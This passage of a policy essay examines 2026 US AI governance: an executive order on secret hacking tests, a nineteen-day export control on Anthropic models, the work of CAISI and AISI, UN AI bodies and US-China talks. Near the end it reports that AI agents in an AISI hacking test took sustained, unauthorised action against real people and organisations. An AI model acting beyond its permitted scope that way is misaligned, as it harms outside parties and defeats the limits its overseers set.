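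The American government's attention has shifted more clearly towards hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies could then volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology might never qualify for this early access.

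CAISI may also have lost some of its freedom to publish. That June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, citing reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). CAISI has published results since then, including a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It is also asking for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what a person could do without it (NIST).

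This looks more like one AI risk taking priority over another than like AI taking priority over biosecurity. It could also happen in a merged institution, where a budget reserved for AI would not protect work on AI's biological risks if directors could spend all of it on hacking risks.

### Nineteen days in June

The fastest American action came from Lutnick rather than from either institute. On 12 June 2026 he sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreigner access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not check the nationality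 of all its users.

In late June the government let Anthropic release the models to selected partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The episode took nineteen days, while the BWC's Working Group has spent four years on its report.

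An export law made this speed possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judges that Lutnick most likely used a 2018 act. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to limit sales of chips to China. If this reading is right, the government applied a power meant for weapons of mass destruction to AI without merging the agencies responsible for them.

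It is much less clear what the order achieved. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to get round the models' safeguards, but that these weaknesses were minor and also existed in other models. If so, withdrawing two models would have done little to stop a determined attacker. The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)). Lutnick said that officials had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026)). But Fox Business could not establish what Anthropic had changed or promised (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

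The secrecy made it hard to rule out a political motive. In February Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over limits on their military use, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June order continued this treatment. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners (DW), which is some evidence against a political motive, though this was a request rather than an order. Publishing the reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether the difference was fair.

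Other countries had no say either, although their companies and public services also lost access to the models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the message to these countries was not to build their future on American AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and said it undercut safety efforts worldwide. Governments that fear another sudden cut-off may turn to Chinese models, which an American licence rule would not cover.

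An international institution could act as quickly under better rules, such as the draft AI treaties' thirty-day limit on emergency changes. Lutnick's order ended in less than thirty days, but only because he chose to end it. A requirement to publish reasons would have delayed the order by a few hours at most, though officials might have had to omit details that could help attackers.

The administration has done little to clarify its process. It finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability in early August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), but had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare argues that if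 the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set the rules.

### What could stop the testing

The February dispute also showed how a quarrel on one subject can threaten work on another. The dispute was about military uses of AI, not the nuclear classifier, but the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* noted that this could affect NNSA's joint work with the company. There is no public sign that the classifier stopped working. Anthropic could keep running it alone but would need NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs.

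Having two institutes offers some protection. If the American government closed CAISI, AISI could continue to test for biological risks. But AISI depends heavily on American companies, because most of the companies that make the leading models are American. The June order as written would have shut out all foreigners, including AISI's British staff. A single decision in Washington could therefore interrupt testing in both countries, even without a merger.

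Companies can also refuse to let the institutes test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed tests before release since 2024, and several others agreed to them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Companies have good reason to cooperate, because the tests find faults they would rather fix early. But a company in a hurry, or one with something to hide, could offer less access or none. The institutes can test models that anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall them.

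Both institutes rely on a small number of specialists. AISI describes its chemistry and biology group as "close-knit" (AISI), which suggests that a few resignations could hurt it badly. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, an outside group briefed CAISI's staff working on biological standards in 2025. Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, warns in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. A merged institution could pay for more specialists, but it would recruit from the same small pool as the national institutes and might weaken them.

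In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and says there is more to do. If the computers used for the test had also held sensitive biological or nuclear information, the agents might have reached that too. The United States limits this danger by keeping nuclear secrets at NNSA, though this also slows cooperation.

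### The UN panel and the talks with China

CAISI's instructions include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which makes it an awkward foundation for a global institution. The UN has two new AI bodies, but neither can test models or make rules. The scientific panel on AI writes one report a year that summarises existing research and makes no recommendations. The Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss that report and compare policies, with meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

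The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The panel could therefore summarise research on whether a chatbot might help a criminal make a pathogen, but its mandate would not cover a government's biological weapons programme or the use of AI in nuclear command. Political support for the panel is also uneven. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in the Assembly to approve its members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

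Before the panel existed, Nabil argued in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should add AI work to its existing agencies rather than build one broad AI agency. Like other critics of the nuclear comparison, Nabil thought governments disagreed too much about the dangers of AI. Under this plan, the IAEA would presumably handle AI in nuclear matters and WHO would handle AI in health. That would avoid most fights over authority, but it would work badly for biological weapons, because the BWC has no comparable agency.

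Smaller groups may move faster. AISI and CAISI belong to an international network of institutes that agrees on good testing methods. The network met in Seoul in July 2026. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of AI companies talked with Trump about a possible global forum for AI standards (Axios' *AI+ Government*). China is not a member of either group, although its companies make some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

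The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

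An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. It would not give either side a right to inspect, and biological weapons do not seem to appear in the public accounts. The clearest commitment on nuclear weapons came earlier, in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. They did not set up any way to verify this.
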